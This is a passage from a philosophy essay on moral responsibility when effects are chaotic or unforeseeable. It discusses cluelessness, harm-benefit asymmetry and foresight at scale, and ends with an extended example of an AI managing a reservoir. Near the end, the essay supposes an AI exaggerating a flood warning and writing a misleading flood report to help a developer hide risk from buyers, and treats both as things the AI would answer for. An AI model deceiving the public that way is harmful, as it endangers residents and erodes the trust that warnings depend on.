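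Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. The principle can lead to contradictions. For example, the chance that a book taken from an unfamiliar shelf is red seems to be one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one eighth if they are eight colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that doctors and scientists could not reason from evidence without some version of it. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), by Elinor Mason, similarly argues that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning requires it.

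Chaos is a better reason for equal odds than ignorance is. Under Lorenz's doubling rule, a narrow group of starting numbers soon covers the whole range almost evenly, wherever it began. If someone knows the first number only to within 0.001, nudging it slightly will change every later number but not the odds of any later outcome. Those odds come from the rule, so they do not depend on how anyone divides up the possibilities.

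Shiller makes a similar argument about history, on the assumption that the world contains many genuinely random events. Between Richard's time and Hitler's, chance reshuffled events so often that sparing Angie probably made little difference to the odds of some genocidal dictator appearing in the 20th century. Shiller illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. After each toss, the next toss uses the coin whose bias matches the result. The chance that toss n still matches the first coin's bias is

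½(1 + 0.96ⁿ).

This is about 83% for the tenth toss but only 50.8% for the hundredth.

The first coin's effect fades because every step can be reversed, but some events are irreversible. If tails ended the game forever, the first coin would matter a great deal, and Smart's Adam and Eve are in that position. We can know without a long forecast that if humanity died out this year, there would be no people in a thousand years.

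Unknown effects also don't cancel out when an agent has reasons to expect them to be mostly good or mostly bad. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The usual estimates of its benefits count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetric, so nothing justifies treating the two possibilities as equally likely. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

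One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single set. Suppose the nets' direct benefit is worth 1 unit and their knock-on effects are worth between −3 and +3, depending on which reasonable probabilities one uses. The total is then between −2 and +4. A liberal rule permits any act unless some alternative is better on all the reasonable probabilities, so it permits both giving and not giving. A strict rule forbids any act that does worse than an alternative on even one of them, so it forbids both. Greaves tentatively prefers a third view, on which there is no fact of the matter about whether either is permissible. She adds that choosing a job or a university course has the same structure, and that few people find such choices paralysing.

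*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim, 2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. A purely simple case is hard to find, since even a trip to the supermarket burns petrol, which has effects that tend in one direction. But an agent can weigh the effects of the petrol and still treat the effects on later traffic accidents as equally likely to be good or bad.

### If harms count for more than benefits

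For remote effects to cancel in expectation, harms and benefits must also have equal weight, and many people deny that they do. Most would say it is wrong to kill one person to save five. If saving a life counts as 1 and causing a death counts as −2, a million remote effects that are each equally likely to save a life or cause a death have a total expected value of −500,000.

MacAskill and Mogensen build their argument on this asymmetry. They imagine a box of enchanted dice. Shaking it earns a dollar and, depending on how the dice fall, either saves a stranger's life or kills someone. Most people would say that nobody should shake the box. But driving to the supermarket also causes some deaths and prevents others, so by the same reasoning people should do as little as possible. *Chaos and Constraints* (Nye 2014) had already drawn a similar conclusion from chaos. Even a hermit who gets up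 only to tend his garden will almost certainly cause deaths by changing the weather, so a strong rule against causing harm would require him to waste away. Nye takes this as a reason to reject the rule. MacAskill and Mogensen think that people who keep it can avoid this conclusion only by accepting a very demanding duty to improve the distant future.

A less drastic reply is that the trip wrongs nobody because it is as likely to help any particular person as to hurt them. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying a computer-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance may improve everyone's chances in advance, but buying it still seems wrong.

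Unlike the shopper, the ambulance's computer can detect the person it is about to kill. An AI that could follow the effects of its acts much further than the shopper can would be more like the ambulance, so equal odds can excuse it only for effects it cannot foresee. This reply shows why the asymmetry need not lead to paralysis for an agent without such foresight, though it does not settle whether harms outweigh benefits.

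### Risk without an identified victim

An agent can foresee that someone will be harmed without being able to say who. Suppose a factory's fumes give each of a million people an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. On average, ten people will die. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. The owner can't say which people will die, and even afterwards doctors may be unable to tell which cancers the fumes caused. The second premise is true here, but the owner is still responsible.

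Nye uses two cases to show that neither distance nor anonymity lessens responsibility by itself. In the first, a driver can save five people from drowning by taking either a road where he will crush one person or a road where he will set off a long chain of machinery that crushes four. In the second, a dictator will shoot five people unless someone either shoots one person or presses a button that sends robots to kill four people picked from a worldwide database. It would be absurd to choose four deaths over one because the chain of causes is longer or the victims' names are unknown.

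People also answer for risks that never lead to harm. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that a test would permit reckless endangerment if it counted only the harms an agent could know would happen.

The second premise therefore excuses fewer acts than it seems to. It covers acts that leave the odds of harm unchanged as far as anyone could tell, such as most remarks, but not acts that recognisably change those odds, such as building a coal plant, even if the harm comes far beyond the range of weather forecasts.

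### Depth and breadth of foresight

Most of an act's effects lie beyond the prediction horizon, as in the story of the confined AI's remark. So the third premise is largely right about how far into the future responsibility extends. But the number of harms an agent can foresee also depends on how many people it deals with.

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years holds 200,000 consultations. Suppose one consultation in a million leads within a week to a serious harm that a careful adviser could have foreseen and prevented. The doctor has roughly an 18% chance of causing at least one such harm in a career. An AI that holds 500 million conversations a day would, at the same rate, cause 500 such harms a day, or about one every three minutes. Because these harms occur within a week, a two-week limit on prediction would not make any of them unforeseeable.

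These harms are also unusually easy to prevent. A doctor makes each decision separately, but a developer can change how an AI answers a type of question for all its users at once. Suppose a correction costs $10 million and prevents all 500 daily harms for a year. That is about $55 per harm, so under the Hand formula the developer would clearly be negligent not to make the correction.

The limit on prediction therefore restricts how far into the future an AI's responsibility extends much more than how many people it covers. The total is bounded, as the reply requires, but the bound grows with the number of users and can be far larger than any human being's. An AI can also still be responsible for a few very distant harms. If it helped someone make a weapon capable of ending human life, the unpredictability of the next thousand years would not excuse it.

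### Agents that steer

The fourth premise is nearly true of ordinary chaotic systems and well supported for some turbulent flows, but nobody has a comparable argument for elections or wars. A more capable AI may also face less complex cluelessness, because some of it comes from evidence that people find hard to weigh. An AI that worked out how saving children's lives affects population growth could resolve part of Greaves's example, though it still could not work out the effects of helping an old lady across the road.

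Even a fixed prediction horizon limits only agents that act once and then wait. An agent that keeps measuring and correcting can hold some chaotic systems on a chosen course, and a trusted forecaster can sometimes choose which of several self-fulfilling forecasts comes true. In both cases, the agent can predict the outcome because it helps cause it. The more power it has over the outcome, the more responsible it is, even though no one else can predict the outcome any better than before.

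An AI does not have a duty to steer every system it can. If it could calm a market or divert a river but nobody has put it in charge of either, it is like a passer-by who saw the escape in *Dorset Yacht*. Once someone puts it in charge of the river, its position is closer to that of the officers.

### A reservoir

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir and considers releasing water to generate electricity during a cold spell. The river below is already high. If the AI releases the water, there is a 2% chance that the river will flood 500 homes within six days, or 10 homes on average. The release would also leave less water for the million people who drink from the reservoir, raising that year's chance of a shortage from 5% to 6%. On average, 10,000 more people would go short of water.

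The flood is within the horizon for weather forecasts. The AI cannot say whether it will happen, but it knows the probability and which homes would be flooded, so it is responsible for the whole risk. It is also responsible for ignoring any safer option. If releasing the water in stages and stopping when heavy rain approached would cut the risk to 0.5%, the expected number of flooded homes would fall from 10 to 2.5. Unless that plan had some serious drawback, the AI could not justify choosing the riskier release.

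The shortage depends on rainfall over many months, which no one can predict day by day because weather is chaotic. So no one can know in advance when a shortage will come or whether this release will be to blame. If a shortage comes, there is only a one-in-six chance that the release made the difference, because five of the six percentage points of risk existed without it. A court that asked whether the release more likely than not caused the shortage would have to say no. But long-run rainfall records show how the odds of a shortage depend on the water level, so before acting the AI can foresee 10,000 more people without enough water, and it is responsible for imposing that risk.

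These numbers alone are not enough to determine what the AI should do. If 2.5 people live in each home, the release would flood out 25 people on average, against 10,000 who go short of water. The two risks are equally serious if being flooded out is 400 times as bad as going short of water. Keeping the water back to reduce either risk would also mean less electricity during the cold weather.

Now suppose that a developer who knows about the floods later freely chooses to build 100 more homes on the flood plain. On a view like Hart and Honoré's, which gives special weight to free and informed acts, the AI is not responsible for that choice, even if planning applications had made it easy to predict. But once families live there, a release like the first would put 600 homes at risk and flood 12 on average. The AI has to count all 12, because the developer's choice does not make the families'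 safety matter less.

The AI would also be responsible for helping the developer hide the risk from buyers. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who knows that a dictator will use the weapons to murder civilians, and that a competitor will sell them if the trader refuses. They think the trader should still refuse, which implies that a harm can count against an agent even when someone else freely chooses to cause it. An AI that wrote a misleading flood report would be in much the same position as the trader.

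A public warning is a reflexive forecast because it can change the outcome it predicts. In the original 500 homes, 1,250 people are at risk, and without a warning the flood would catch 25 of them on average. If the AI publishes that figure and 60% of the residents leave, the average falls to 10, so the forecast is wrong because people acted on it. The AI could instead give a conditional warning that anyone who stays has a 2% chance of being flooded, which remains correct no matter who leaves.

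Exaggerating the risk could protect more people at first but endanger more later. If the AI announced a 20% chance of a flood and 90% of the residents left, the flood would catch only 2.5 people on average. But no flood would follow 49 times out of 50, and residents would learn to ignore the warnings. If only 20% left the next time, the average would rise to 20, twice as many as with an honest warning that people believed. The AI cannot predict exactly who will leave, but it can estimate how people will respond to each announcement. It is therefore responsible for the effects of the announcement it chooses, including the later loss of trust.

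Other effects could be good or bad. A shortage might persuade the city to build a desalination plant that protects it for decades, or to pump groundwater until the wells run dry. This is complex cluelessness, and chaos only partly explains it. The AI could study what other cities did after shortages, and if that takes little effort, it is responsible for failing to do so. If the evidence is still mixed, it can choose a smaller release that gives the city more time to decide.

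The release will also slightly change the air above the river, and within weeks the weather everywhere will differ from what it would have been. Years later, a storm will kill people who would have lived if the AI had kept the water back, and others will live because a different storm never formed. The AI is not responsible for that storm, because it cannot predict with any instrument who will die or live, and it has no reason to think that releasing the water makes deadly storms more likely than keeping it back.
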